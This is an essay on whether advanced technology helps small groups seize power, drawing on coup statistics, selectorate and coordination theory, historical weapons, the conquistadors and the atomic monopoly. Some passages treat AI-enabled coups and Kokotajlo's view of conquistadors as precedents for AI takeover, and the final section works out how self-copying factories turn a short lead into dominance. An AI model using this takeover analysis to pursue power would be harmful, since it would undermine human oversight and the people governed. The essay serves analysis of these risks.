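# Does advanced technology make it easier or harder for a small group to seize power?

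## What a small group needs in order to take and keep power

A person or group seizes power by gaining control of a state, or of the world, through means that the existing rules do not allow. The most familiar form is the military coup, in which officers overthrow a president or prime minister. An elected leader can also seize power while in office by stripping the courts and the legislature of any means to stop him. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes* (2026) reports more than 490 failed and successful coups since 1950.

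A group that seizes power needs people to carry weapons, collect taxes and grow food. It also needs other powerful people to decide that stopping the takeover is not worth the risk. A group's *required coalition* is the smallest set of people whose active cooperation it needs to take and keep control. A new weapon or machine might shrink that coalition, or it might arm the people outside it. In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom worried that an elite group, or even one individual, could gain a decisive advantage through superintelligent AI or through advanced molecular nanotechnology, which would build products by programmed placement of atoms and molecules. Whether either technology could give a small group that advantage depends on what such a group lacks today, which is mostly a question for political science.

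### Four different outcomes

Arguments about small groups and power often slide between four outcomes that make very different demands on the people attempting them.

One way to take power is to take over a state from inside. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne define a coup attempt as an illegal and open attempt by soldiers or other elites within the state apparatus to unseat the chief executive (*Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, 2011). They exclude "self-coups", in which the executive grabs more power, because the executive stays in office. Other scholars include them. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the Forethought institute, told Daniel Filan in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* that the best example of a complete self-coup is Venezuela, which went from a healthy democracy in the mid-twentieth century to an authoritarian state by 2020, with no single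 day on which the change happened. In both kinds of coup, the ruler ends up with ministries and armed forces that already exist, and most of the people in them go back to work.

A group attacking a state from outside has to beat the defending army, or frighten it into giving up, and must then find people to run the country. Rebels count as outside attackers if no part of the government is on their side. Tanzania's army drove out the Ugandan dictator Idi Amin in 1979, and Powell and Thyne do not count his fall as a coup because foreigners were the main actors. They do count Iran in 1953, where Iranians overthrew the government with help from the CIA.

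The third outcome, dominating the world, has no historical example. Bostrom coined the word *singleton* for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control major matters such as taxation and territory. The term applies however the order came about, so it covers both a world dictatorship and a democratic world republic that everybody had joined willingly. In his later book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom used the term *decisive strategic advantage* for a lead large enough that its holder could achieve complete world domination. A group with such a lead might choose not to use it, and a singleton might form by treaty without anyone having had a decisive strategic advantage.

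Finally, a group can cause great destruction without gaining power. On 11 September 2001, nineteen hijackers killed nearly 3,000 people, but al-Qaeda gained control of no American institution. To rule, a group needs people to keep turning up for work, which a purely destructive attack does not require. So a weapon that let ten people kill a million would not, by itself, let them govern the survivors. They could try blackmail, but they would have to keep the threat credible for years while a whole society looked for ways to disarm them.

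### Seizing power and holding it

Powell and Thyne count a coup as successful if the perpetrators seize power and hold it for at least seven days. By that rule, the Soviet hardliners who removed Mikhail Gorbachev for three days in August 1991 failed. Powell and Thyne admit that a week is somewhat arbitrary. They considered asking instead whether the plotters had installed a government of their choosing, but some plotters do not want to govern. For example, the officers who took over Mauritania in 2005 organised elections and barred members of the military from standing. The seven-day rule makes it easy to check whether a group seized power, but we can learn very little from it about whether the group could keep power.

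Niger shows that keeping power can take different support from seizing it. In 2023 General Abdourahamane Tchiani, commander of the Presidential Guard, overthrew the elected president his unit was meant to protect. He then dissolved the political parties, promoted officers with personal ties to him and extended his rule to at least 2030. On 29 August 2026 soldiers tried to overthrow him, fighting his forces for several hours in the capital. In allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026), the coup scholar Salah Ben Hammou traces the attempt to junior officers and frontline troops who bear the costs of a worsening jihadist insurgency and have little say in how the army fights it. Tchiani survived, and Russia claims that its troops helped, according to allAfrica's *Niger Junta Remains in Control After Attempted Coup* (2026). Russia has an obvious interest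 in making that claim, but if it is true, Tchiani took power with his own guardsmen and needed a foreign army's help to keep it three years later.

Broader data show the same pattern. *Coups and regimes*, a statistical study built on Powell and Thyne's data, finds that military regimes account for 5.6% of country-years (one country observed for one year) but more than 22% of coups. Regimes run by a dominant party account for 22.6% of country-years but 16.7% of coups. Part of this gap must come from selection, because countries that end up with juntas were already prone to coups. Still, it fits the view that when a group rules through the army alone, its successor is likely to come from the army.

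### Whom a ruler depends on

Soldiers are the obvious dependency, but they are rarely enough. Davidson gave Filan the example of a military government in Ghana that ended up handing power back because dissatisfaction had spread through so many parts of society. The rulers still had the guns. What they lacked was a country that worked, and for that they needed the cooperation of people whom they could not usefully shoot. (Davidson thinks that sufficiently powerful AI could replace many of those people.)

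Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow turned this kind of dependence into a formal theory in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). They describe every political system by two numbers. The *selectorate*, of size S, is everyone who can have a say in choosing the ruler. The *winning coalition*, of size W, is the part of the selectorate whose support the ruler needs to stay in power. W may be millions of voters in a democracy or a few dozen officers in a junta.

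The ruler buys support with private rewards, which only coalition members receive, and with public goods such as roads, which everybody uses. If he has $100 million to spend, he can give 1,000 supporters $100,000 each, and bribery works well. With a million supporters, each would get only $100, and he would do better to build the road. According to this theory, small coalitions produce corrupt government more or less regardless of the ruler's character.

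Supporters' loyalty depends on the ratio W/S. A supporter who defects to a challenger may not get a place in the next coalition, because the challenger can fill it with other people once he is in office. If he fills it at random, the defector's chance of a place is W/S. With a coalition of 1,000 and a selectorate of one million, that chance is one in a thousand. Even if the challenger hands out the entire $100 million, each place is worth $100,000, so the defector can expect 0.001 × $100,000, or $100. The sitting ruler only has to pay each supporter a little more than that and can keep almost everything else. The full model is less extreme, since a challenger can offer a large reward up front. But *Coups and regimes* lists the fear of broken promises as one of the main obstacles to recruiting plotters, along with the purges that often follow a successful coup.

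The theory explains well why a narrow regime can last for decades. It explains less about people outside the winning coalition, whom it mostly treats as having no leverage. Dock workers whom nobody consults are outside the coalition, but a long enough dock strike could bring down the government. The required coalition must therefore include people who supply something the ruler cannot do without, whether or not anyone asks for their political support.

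### Why officers join the side they expect to win

When a coup begins, officers across the country have to choose a side quickly and with poor information. In *Seizing Power*, Naunihal Singh bases his theory of coups on this problem, drawing on 300 hours of interviews with participants and his own list of 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000. He thinks a coup is better understood as a coordination game than as a battle, which the stronger force wins, or a kind of election, which the more popular side wins. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* defines a coordination game as a situation in which each person has an incentive to do what the others are doing, and so acts on beliefs about what they will do.

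A little algebra (a simplification, and not Singh's own) shows how strong this effect can be. Say an officer dislikes the plotters but thinks they will win with probability *q*. Ending up on the losing side, whichever side that is, costs him *L*: his career, or his life. Acting against his convictions costs him *d*. If he joins the coup he can expect to lose (1 − *q*)*L* + *d*, and if he stays loyal he can expect to lose *qL*. Joining is the better choice when

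*q* > 1/2 + *d*/(2*L*).

If ending up on the losing side is ten times as bad as betraying his convictions, an officer who opposes a coup will back it once he thinks it has a 55% chance of success. A colleague who likes the plotters will back it at 45%. Even if their politics are far apart, their thresholds differ by only ten percentage points. *When the world's at stake*, a War on the Rocks review of Singh's book, reports his conclusion in much starker terms: ideology does not matter in military coups.

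A hated government can survive for years because each officer expects the others to defend it. But in a case Davidson described to Filan, a tenth of an army overthrows a government that most of the other soldiers prefer. The majority loses because its members cannot find out that they are a majority. Asking colleagues what they think is dangerous when the new rulers may already have won. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* also stresses how hard it is for officers on the ground to tell whether a coup has a chance.

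Another review, in Australian Outlook, points to the high correlation Singh finds between the plotters' rank and their success. He explains it by senior officers' power to shape what everyone else in the army believes. But generals also command more troops, so we would expect the same correlation if coups were battles. The failed Soviet coup of 1991 is better evidence for Singh's explanation, because it is hard to explain as a battle. Its leaders included the defence minister and the head of the KGB, who on paper controlled nearly all the force in the country. According to War on the Rocks, Boris Yeltsin and his allies ran a misinformation campaign that convinced the army and the public that the plotters had no support and that their soldiers were deserting. The plotters came to doubt that their troops would obey, and they called off the attack on parliament.

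Force still matters, however. ADF Magazine reports that a coup attempt in Benin failed in late 2025 after regional security forces and the Nigerian air force intervened. The intervention may have worked partly by changing what Beninese officers expected to happen, but that expectation depended on real aircraft from a country whose pilots were not choosing a side based on what they expected others to do.

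### How often coups succeed

About half of all coup attempts succeed, and the share varies little between sources. In their original article, Powell and Thyne merged 14 earlier lists, checked the entries against news reports and removed plots and rumours, partly because governments invent plots to justify repression. That left 457 attempts between 1950 and 2010, of which 227 (49.7%) succeeded. *Coups and regimes*, using a later release, counts 491 attempts through 2023, of which 245 (49.9%) succeeded. There were about 4 attempts per 100 country-years.

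Powell and Thyne's list has grown since. Soldiers took power in Guinea-Bissau and Madagascar at the end of 2025, and Powell provisionally added the August 2026 attempt in Niger on the day it happened. He warned that substantial revisions to the whole dataset would follow within weeks. A few new cases cannot move the success rate far from half, but a thorough recoding might. Another list, the Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, contains 472 realised coups and 408 failed attempts from 1945 to early 2026, a success rate of 54%. It has nearly twice as many events as Powell and Thyne's, presumably because its definition of a coup is broader.

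These figures cover only plotters who acted. Most would-be plotters never do, and those who do choose their moment, so the figures don't give the odds for every small group that wants to rule a country. *Coups and regimes* treats the decision to act as a bet. If success brings a gain *B*, failure brings a loss *C* and the chance of success is *p*, a plotter should act only when *pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*. The study then treats *B* and *C* as roughly equal, on the ground that nobody can measure either, and concludes that plotters need at least a 50% chance of success. That step is weak, because two quantities that can't be measured can still be very different. Solving for *p* gives a threshold of *C*/(*B* + *C*), so a plotter who thinks the loss would be three times the gain should wait for a 75% chance. The observed success rate of about half would then suggest that many plotters were overconfident,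 or that they were desperate and acted because they expected a purge.

The 50% figure also covers only people who start inside the state, because Powell and Thyne's definition of a coup requires it. *Coup leaders* (Eschenauer-Engler and Herre, 2026) finds that soldiers lead most coups and that high-ranking officers are the largest group among the leaders. These people had already spent careers gaining the authority that makes others listen. The figure therefore doesn't apply to, say, the founders of a company who have a powerful new technology but no allies in the army. How common coups are also depends on the country. Lawfare quotes Singh's finding that 80% of countries in sub-Saharan Africa had at least one attempt between 1950 and 2000, compared with 50% in Asia, and Davidson notes that coups are very rare in robust democracies.

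### Three quantities that a technology can change

A technology can make seizing power easier or harder only by changing at least one of three things: the size of the coalition required, the group's lead over its rivals, and the strength of resistance. We can measure the lead as lead time, which is how long one group has a capability before its nearest rival has it too. Leads end through *diffusion*, the spread of a capability from its first holder to others by sale, theft, imitation or independent invention. Resistance is what everybody outside the coalition, including foreign governments, is able and willing to do to stop the group. The table applies these factors to three cases.

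| Case | Outcome | Required coalition | Lead over rivals | Resistance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Palace coup: Niger, 2023 | Takeover from inside | Small at first (a guard unit), then most of the army and the civil service | Surprise only | Weak in 2023, armed and inside the ranks by 2026 |
| Foreign conquest: Uganda, 1979 | Defeat from outside | Large: a national army and the state behind it | No lasting technological lead | Months of war |
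| Terrorist attack: United States, 2001 | Destruction without rule | Nineteen attackers and the network behind them | Surprise only, gone within hours | Too late for most of the victims, overwhelming against any attempt to govern |

The coalition in Niger could start small because the plotters were taking over an organisation that was already running. Tanzania had to bring its own organisation to overthrow Amin, and its victory did not settle who would govern Uganda, since Amin's first successor lasted about ten weeks. In the September 11 attacks, the hijackers lost the advantage of surprise that same morning, when passengers on the fourth plane learned what had happened to the others and fought back.

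None of the three groups had a significant technological lead. This is typical of coups and terrorism, and it is one reason their history is a poor guide to what a large lead could do. The extreme case is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that the combined resistance of all rivals no longer matters. Even that would not remove the need for a coalition, because the leader of a state far ahead of every other could still be overthrown by his own guards.

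## What earlier weapons and communications did to the distribution of power

The number of guards a ruler needs depends partly on the guards' weapons and on whether his subjects can get the same ones. Several writers have tried to turn this into a general law for predicting whether any new weapon will help a small group or the wider population.

### Cheap weapons and expensive ones

George Orwell made the best-known attempt to explain how weapons affect the distribution of power in *You and the Atom Bomb*, published ten weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima in 1945. He proposed that despotism tends to flourish when the dominant weapon is expensive or hard to make, and that ordinary people have a chance when it is cheap and simple. He classed tanks, battleships and bombers as despotic weapons, and rifles, muskets, longbows and hand grenades as democratic ones.

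A government that can watch a few tank factories can't watch every workshop that might make muskets. Orwell's best example is the flintlock musket, which people could make almost anywhere and which he credits with making the American and French revolutions possible. The later breech-loading rifle was more complicated, but scores of countries could produce it and it was easy to smuggle, so Boers, Moroccans and even Tibetans could fight for their independence. After that, he thought, every advance favoured the state over the individual. He counted five states able to wage war on a grand scale in 1939 and only three by the time he wrote.

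The longbow fits the rule badly, although it is on Orwell's list. It was cheap, and in 1363 Edward III ordered Englishmen to practise with it, but they gained no say in government. In 1381 his grandson's ministers put down the Peasants' Revolt. One reason may be that a longbow takes years to master, so owning one did not make a ploughman the equal of a professional soldier.

In *Introduction to Weapons Systems and Political Stability*, the historian Carroll Quigley (1983) classified weapons by both their price and the training they require. An *amateur* weapon is one that an ordinary man can buy with no more than a year's savings and learn to use within weeks or months, while a *specialist* weapon is expensive and takes long training. Quigley's clearest example of specialist weapons is Europe around 1100, when fewer than one man in a hundred could afford to be a knight or own a castle, and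 the work of more than a hundred peasants supported each mounted fighter. He placed the golden age of amateur weapons at about 1880, when an American could buy a Winchester rifle or a Colt revolver for not much more than $100 and, he claimed, no government had anything better. If most men can get the best weapons, a minority will struggle to force its rule on them, and politics drifts towards majority rule.

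The claim about 1880 is too strong, since governments already had artillery and Gatling guns. The Paris Commune of 1871 is a bigger problem, because the Parisians who rose against the French government had modern rifles and plenty of cannon, and the army still crushed them in a week. The two sides differed mainly in organisation, which Quigley admits his scheme neglects.

It is also hard to say what would count against his theory, because the lag between a change in weapons and a change in politics varies so much. In his table, amateur weapons arrive in 1780 and democracy in 1830, while specialist weapons return in 1917 and authoritarian politics in 1934. In the Bronze Age the lag is 500 years. The period since 1945 ought to count against the theory, because Japan, Spain, Poland and many other countries became democracies while their governments owned tanks and jets that no citizen could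 afford.

Quigley also distinguishes between attack and defence, and the balance between them affects how large a territory one ruler can hold. When walls can withstand siege weapons, a local lord can ignore his king. When attack gets stronger, as it did with the spread of firearms, political units tend to grow. The same weapon could therefore concentrate power in fewer, larger states while spreading it more widely within each one.

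### How many people the weapon needs

In *Military Organization and Society*, the sociologist Stanislav Andreski defined a *military participation ratio*, roughly the share of a population that the state uses for war. According to History News Network's *Stanislav Andreski*, he thought the ability to compel people by violence was the only form of power that did not derive from another. It follows that society becomes more equal when rulers need most of the population to fight, because they have to offer those people something in return. Rulers who can win with a few expensive warriors don't have to offer the rest anything.

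The economists Alberto Alesina, Bryony Reich and Alessandro Riboni describe how European states switched from mercenaries to conscripts from the late eighteenth century, in a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Nation-building, nationalism, and wars* (2017). To get people to accept fighting, elites began to provide public goods and took less for themselves. Elites also tried to make the population more homogeneous, which shows that a government can try to change what its soldiers want instead of giving it to them.

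Communist Mongolia does not fit the pattern of mass armies bringing ordinary people political power. Reason's *Marxists* (1985) put its "force ratio" at 21.2, or about 21 soldiers per thousand people, which is extremely high for a country with nobody it could plausibly attack. Yet Mongolians got no competitive elections. Andreski's theory partly allows for this because it treats the ease of suppressing people as a separate factor. The coordination problem from the study of coups also helps explain it. Conscripts can bargain only if each expects the others to refuse orders too, and a one-party state works hard to prevent that.

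*Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) has the best data on what determines the size of armies. It records the armed forces of thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000 and analyses 443 country-years of war. The average share of the population in the armed forces barely changed for three centuries and then doubled.

| Century | Average wartime force | Share of population |
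| --- | --- | --- |
| 17th | 95,000 | 1.8% |
| 18th | 180,000 | 1.6% |
| 19th | 482,000 | 1.7% |
| 20th | 2,763,000 | 3.4% |

Their explanation is the railway. Before railways, most armies lived off the land they marched across. Napoleon's troops moved fast partly because they would have starved if they had stayed put. Trains could bring enough food for millions of men in one place, and the telegraph let generals command them. Late in the twentieth century, guided missiles could hit a target without an army near it, so governments had less reason to raise such large forces.

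The first test of this compared forces before and after certain dates. After 1859, when France made the first significant military use of railways, wartime forces were larger by about 2 million men and by 2.1% of the population. After 1970, roughly when modern cruise missiles arrived, they were smaller by about 1.2 million men and 2% of the population. The French Revolution, which many scholars treat as the birth of the mass army, made no detectable difference across the thirteen powers. The second test compared troop numbers with the length of each country's rail network. An extra 1,000 kilometres of track was associated with about 44,000 more troops, or 32,000 to 35,000 after controlling for population, income and other factors.

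The causation could run the other way if states that wanted big armies built more railways. Onorato and colleagues respond with evidence that governments expecting war tended to nationalise their railways but, with a few exceptions, did not lay more track. They have no similar evidence for cruise missiles, and great powers have fought few wars since 1970. Of their main estimates, only the effect of railways on army size held up when they allowed for shocks common to all countries in a given year. I would therefore put a fair amount of weight on their explanation of the mass army's rise and much less on their explanation of its decline.

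The railway result does not fit Orwell's rule well. Few technologies have cost more than railways, and only a state or a large company could build one, so by his rule they should have served despotism. Railways did make states far stronger, but they also made it worthwhile to enlist almost everybody, and most European powers stopped letting the middle classes buy their way out of service only after armies had begun to use trains. In the same data, democracies put an extra 1.3% or so of their population in uniform. Andreski would predict this, but it could equally mean that citizens with a vote are more willing to fight.

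More recent evidence fits Orwell's view better. *Jumping the Gun* (Hariri and Wingender, 2023) tracked the spread of 29 military technologies useful for repression between 1820 and 2010, and found that they spread faster than economic development did. A poor autocracy could import machine guns long before it had a large, educated middle class to resist the regime. *The Perils of Modern Arms*, the pair's article in Broadstreet, reports that at a given income, autocracies with better weapons than the median are only half as likely to democratise. Part of that gap may arise because autocrats who fear revolt buy more weapons, although Hariri and Wingender argue that the effect is causal.

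One of their 29 technologies is the breech-loading rifle, which Orwell thought favored the weak. Both views can be right, because the rifle helped whoever could get it in large numbers. In Morocco that included the rebels, but elsewhere it was mostly the army. Wingender adds, in Scientia's *Asger Wingender and Jacob Hariri*, that cheaper weapons have helped autocrats, who now need less money and fewer loyal men. A weapon's effect depends on whether subjects can afford it or only governments can.

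### Radio, television and the phone

If officers in a coup join the side they expect to win, then anyone who can talk to all of them at once has a large advantage. A broadcasting station gives that advantage to whoever holds a single building, which a platoon can capture. For much of the twentieth century, plotters made the radio station one of their first targets. Orwell noticed a related effect between countries, where people had hoped that radio would promote international understanding, but governments used it to seal their populations off from one another.

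Cheap radio receivers could undo some of this. In April 1961 four French generals seized Algiers to stop President Charles de Gaulle from giving up Algeria. They controlled the local station, but many of their conscripts owned transistor radios and heard de Gaulle's broadcast from Paris ordering them not to obey the generals. Enough of them refused that the revolt collapsed within days.

On the night of 15 July 2016, part of the Turkish army blocked the bridges over the Bosphorus, flew jets over Ankara and occupied the state broadcaster, TRT. Soldiers forced a presenter to announce that the armed forces had taken control. That might have been enough in 1960. But President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, who was on holiday, video-called a journalist at the private channel CNN Türk, and she held her phone up to the studio camera while he asked people to fill the streets. Large crowds did, and the coup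 had failed by the next day. About 250 people died resisting it.

Turkey's failed 2016 coup is weak evidence that smartphones have made coups harder. Erdoğan reached most people through television, because the plotters had neglected the private channels. Mosques also called people into the streets over their loudspeakers. The plotters had started hours ahead of schedule for fear of discovery, and the chief of the general staff refused to join them. They also used phones themselves, coordinating part of the operation through a WhatsApp group.

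Phones also depend on networks that a few companies run and an army can shut down. In February 2021, Myanmar's army disrupted phone and internet services while it arrested the country's elected leaders, and the coup succeeded. Mobile communication gives plotters more to seize than a single radio station does, but it doesn't prevent them from seizing it. A government already in office may not need to seize anything.

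### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

The strongest apparent counterexamples to the view that conquest requires a large coalition come from the early sixteenth century. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts developments in AI, cites three as precedents for takeover by a small force, including a takeover by AI.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people, but he took the emperor hostage in his own palace and conquered the capital, Tenochtitlan, within about two years. Francisco Pizarro arrived in the even larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, ambushed the emperor at a meeting and ruled for a time through captives and puppets. Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, and by 1513 he had captured a string of ports from which Portugal could try to control Indian Ocean trade.

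Kokotajlo thinks the Europeans had better technology, but not overwhelmingly better, and that their other advantage was diplomatic and strategic skill gained from experience. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he says he was arguing against a simplistic model of military conflict in which a group must be stronger than everyone else combined to take over. If he is right, a group with a modest technological lead and a good grasp of local politics can take over even if it starts very small.

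Native allies supplied the strength that Cortés's own force lacked. By his figures, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 allies for the final attack on Tenochtitlan, so Spaniards made up roughly 1% of the army or less. The allies resented Aztec rule, and many came from cities that had been fighting the Aztecs or considering revolt before he arrived. One could also describe these events as a Mexican civil war from which a small foreign contingent emerged in power. Cortés needed an enormous coalition, but he did not have to build it from nothing, and its members did not know what they were helping to create.

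Gardiner writes in *The Aztec Empire* that the Spanish sources recast the conquest as a just war and infantilise the native population. Men who wrote that way had a strong motive to exaggerate their own cunning and play down the choices of their allies. This is another reason to be cautious about Kokotajlo's explanation, which relies on that cunning.

The main objection to his argument was that disease did most of the conquering. Old World infections, especially smallpox, killed a huge part of the American population. The timing in Mexico counts against the simple version of this objection, because smallpox seems to have arrived with a second Spanish expedition, sent to arrest Cortés, when he already held the emperor captive. It then killed his allies as well as his enemies. The objection is stronger in Peru, where Pizarro arrived during an epidemic and a civil war. Disease played no part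 in Afonso's victories.

The disagreement is about what an epidemic does to a state. If a small force conquers an empire 10,000 times its size after disease has destroyed 90% of the empire's strength, it has still beaten something 1,000 times its size, and Kokotajlo's conclusion mostly holds. The critics reply that strength doesn't fall in proportion to deaths. If nine people in ten die, nobody knows who is in command, and there may be no state left to conquer. Kokotajlo once limited his claim to "times of chaos and disruption", but withdrew the limit after reading three histories of the conquests. I think he should have kept it, at least for Peru.

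Other critics think he understates the importance of the technology. European infantry took centuries to learn how to resist heavy cavalry, and the Incas first faced it when Pizarro arrived. Inca forces did better against horsemen once they had some experience. In the Indian Ocean, some of Afonso's enemies had more cannons than he did, but he had better ships. The Aztecs and Incas lacked time to adapt, since the decisive events took months or a couple of years. Japan faced a comparable gap when American warships arrived in 1853, but it had several decades to buy, copy and reorganise, and nobody conquered it.

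The three men may also not be representative. Kokotajlo says that the conquistadors had few failures. But Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés had defeated on the Mexican coast, later led about 300 men into the interior of Florida, and four of them survived. Florida had no rich, centralised empire whose leadership he could seize. Robert Clive succeeded in Bengal in 1757, when his East India Company force beat a far larger army whose commander, Mir Jafar, had agreed to betray his ruler.

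None of the three conquerors kept what he won. The Spanish crown took the government of Mexico from Cortés, rival Spaniards murdered Pizarro in 1541, and Afonso lost his post to political enemies at home. Inca resistance lasted until 1572. A few hundred people could overthrow an empire's rulers, but holding the empire took a European state that could keep sending ships, officials and settlers for generations.

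### Four years with the only atomic bombs

From July 1945 to August 1949, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. *Urges to violence* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022) quotes the scholar H. Bruce Franklin on a nineteenth-century American cult of superweapons, which were supposed to let America defeat evil empires and end war. But the atomic monopoly did not let the United States rule the world, or even keep the Soviet Union out of eastern Europe.

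One reason is that the United States had few bombs. Its stockpile was 9 in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947, 50 in mid-1948 and about 170 in mid-1949, according to declassified figures. In 1948 only about thirty bombers could carry them, and those needed bases in allied countries to reach most Soviet targets. In May 1949 a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon estimated the effects of hitting 70 Soviet cities with 133 bombs. They expected up to 2.7 million deaths and a loss of 30% to 40% of Soviet industrial capacity. They did not expect the bombing to make the Soviet Union surrender or to stop its army from advancing into western Europe.

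Quigley's distinction between weapons that kill and weapons that compel explains much of how earlier weapons affected the distribution of power. A policeman with a baton can use just enough force to get a prisoner into a van. A man with a hand grenade can threaten the prisoner or kill him, but can't use the grenade to move him into the van if he refuses to go. Atomic bombs have the same limitation on a much larger scale. To govern the Soviet Union, the Americans would have had to occupy it, and they had cut their armed forces from about 12 million in 1945 to about 1.6 million two years later.

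The Truman administration never seriously considered using the American nuclear monopoly to conquer the world, although some people urged it to threaten war while it could. In 1946 it proposed international control of atomic energy, on terms that Moscow rejected. Because the administration did not want world rule, we can learn little from this episode about what a more ruthless government could have done. But Truman's character was not the only restraint. A president who wanted to conquer the world would have needed Congress to pay for it, allies to lend their airfields, and millions of conscripts who had spent the autumn of 1945 demanding to go home.

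The American monopoly on the bomb ended quickly. Orwell had reported a consensus that the Russians would have the bomb within a few years, while General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, thought they might need twenty. They took four, with help from spies. The price did not protect the lead either. The Nation's *Atom Bomb* (1945) put it at $2 billion, the cost of nine days of the war, which was far more than any private group could afford but well within the means of a determined great power.

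The monopoly became more valuable as the stockpile grew. Between mid-1947 and mid-1949 the stockpile doubled about every six and a half months, and by 1955 the United States had more than 2,000 warheads and long-range bombers to carry them. If the Soviet test had come in 1959 instead of 1949, the Harmon committee's reasoning about industry and surrender would have been badly out of date. A four-year lead was too short for this weapon because the United States had almost no bombs for most of that time. A ten-year lead might have been long enough for something close to a decisive strategic advantage, even if the problem of occupation remained.

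Hans Morgenthau, a founder of the realist school in international relations, thought that technology had removed the old obstacle to a world empire. In *Politics Among Nations*, first published in 1948, he argued that earlier conquerors could not move troops and orders fast enough to hold the whole world, and often faced subjects whose weapons were about as good as theirs. He thought a nation with a monopoly of nuclear weapons and of the main means of transport and communication could conquer the world and hold it for as long as it kept that monopoly. In 1948 the United States had only the nuclear monopoly and was about to lose it, so the fact that it didn't conquer the world doesn't refute Morgenthau. His conditions are hard to meet, though, because a would-be world ruler would have to hold several monopolies at once and prevent everyone else from breaking any of them.

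Orwell's forecast of the bomb's political effects was better than most. He expected two or three super-states that could not conquer one another and would tacitly agree not to use the weapon, a situation he called a "cold war". He thought these states might prove "horribly stable". The Los Angeles Times' *Orwell's 5 greatest essays* (2013) points out that he did not foresee one of them collapsing. The Soviet Union still had tens of thousands of warheads in 1991, but they were no use against officials, soldiers and republics that had stopped obeying Moscow.

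### Cost, numbers and copying

Orwell's rule about the price of weapons works best when it also accounts for how many people must cooperate to use a weapon and how soon others get it.

| Technology | Who could afford it | People it needed | Who copied it, and how fast | Effect on power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knights and castles | Fewer than one man in a hundred | Few fighters, many peasants to feed them | Other lords, but not peasants | A small class ruled locally |
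| Muskets and early rifles | Many ordinary people | Large numbers of infantry | Rebels and small nations, fairly quickly | Harder to rule people by force alone |
| Railway armies | Industrial states | Millions of conscripts | Other great powers, within decades | Stronger states that needed their citizens more |
| Tanks and attack aircraft | Governments, including poor ones | Comparatively few crews | Other governments, but not their subjects | Autocrats safer at home |
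| Atomic bombs, 1945–1949 | A great power | Few to drop them, an army to occupy | One rival, in four years | Stalemate between states |

The copying column covers two kinds of rival: other governments and a government's own subjects. If other governments can copy a weapon but subjects can't, the result is probably many secure rulers instead of one world ruler. If subjects can copy it too, a government may lose control of its own territory. To rule the world, a small group would need a technology that neither kind of rival could copy in time, and nothing in the table comes close to that.

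Every case in the table also depended on the work of large numbers of people, even where few of them fought. Peasants fed the knights, railwaymen ran the trains, and more than 100,000 people worked on the first atomic bombs. All of these people had some ability to stop working. None of these cases is a precedent for a machine that could build copies of itself, and then weapons, without farmers or factory workers.

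## Self-replicating nanotechnology and the group that needs no suppliers

In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the engineer K. Eric Drexler described a *replicating assembler*, a hypothetical device about the size of a bacterium or smaller. It would pick up molecules and bond them where its program specified, building a huge range of objects, including another assembler. Making things this way is called *molecular manufacturing*. Ordinary factories cut, melt and mould lumps of many trillions of atoms, while a molecular factory would put each molecule exactly where the designer wanted it, much as the ribosomes in a living cell build a protein by joining amino acids one at a time.

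Much of the book is hopeful, but Drexler also warned that a state with replicating assemblers could build advanced weapons quickly and in vast numbers, so the first power to have them might dominate the rest. He expected some government to control this "leading force." He also thought a state with assemblers would no longer need its people to make, move or grow things, which is the work most of them do. If advanced AI replaced the engineers and administrators too, he thought, the state could discard its people instead of having to control them.

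Drexler has since given up the free-living assembler. In *Engines of Creation 2.0*, Drexler (2006) calls tiny self-replicating machines needlessly complex and inefficient, and proposes a desktop factory instead. A 10-kilogram factory would turn simple industrial chemicals into 10 kilograms of products in a few hours or less. He had complained in *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004) that talk of runaway machines eating the planet had distracted people from serious issues, such as strategic competition.

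His change of mind only partly affects the takeover argument. A factory that makes its own weight in products within hours could presumably make a second factory, so the number of factories could still double. But a desktop factory can't gather its own materials, so the group would still depend on suppliers of chemicals and electricity, who could stop delivering.

### From a copying machine to world rule

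To get from one self-copying factory to control of the world, a group needs all of the following to be true:

1. The factory can copy every part of itself, without anything that outsiders could refuse to sell.
2. It copies itself quickly compared with the group's lead over its nearest rival.
3. The group can therefore build up a much larger stock of factories than its rival has.
4. It can turn their output into weapons that beat everybody else's, including the weapons that already exist.
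5. With those weapons it can govern people, as well as kill them.

The step from a short lead to a large stock is simple mathematics. Say that two groups each start with one factory, and that a stock of factories doubles in a time *T*. The leader starts earlier by a lead time *L*. At time *t* the leader has 2^(*t*/*T*) factories and the rival has 2^((*t* − *L*)/*T*). Dividing one by the other gives

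ratio of stocks = 2^(*L*/*T*).

As long as both groups keep doubling, the ratio does not change with the time *t*. It depends only on how many doublings fit into the lead.

| Doubling time | One-day lead | One-week lead | Three-month lead | One-year lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One day | 2 | 128 | Beyond any physical limit | Beyond any physical limit |
| One week | 1.10 | 2 | About 8,000 | Beyond any practical limit |
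| Five weeks | 1.02 | 1.15 | 6 | About 1,400 |
| One year | 1.002 | 1.01 | 1.19 | 2 |

A one-week lead could therefore be enormous or almost worthless. "Only a week ahead" tells us very little until we know the doubling time.

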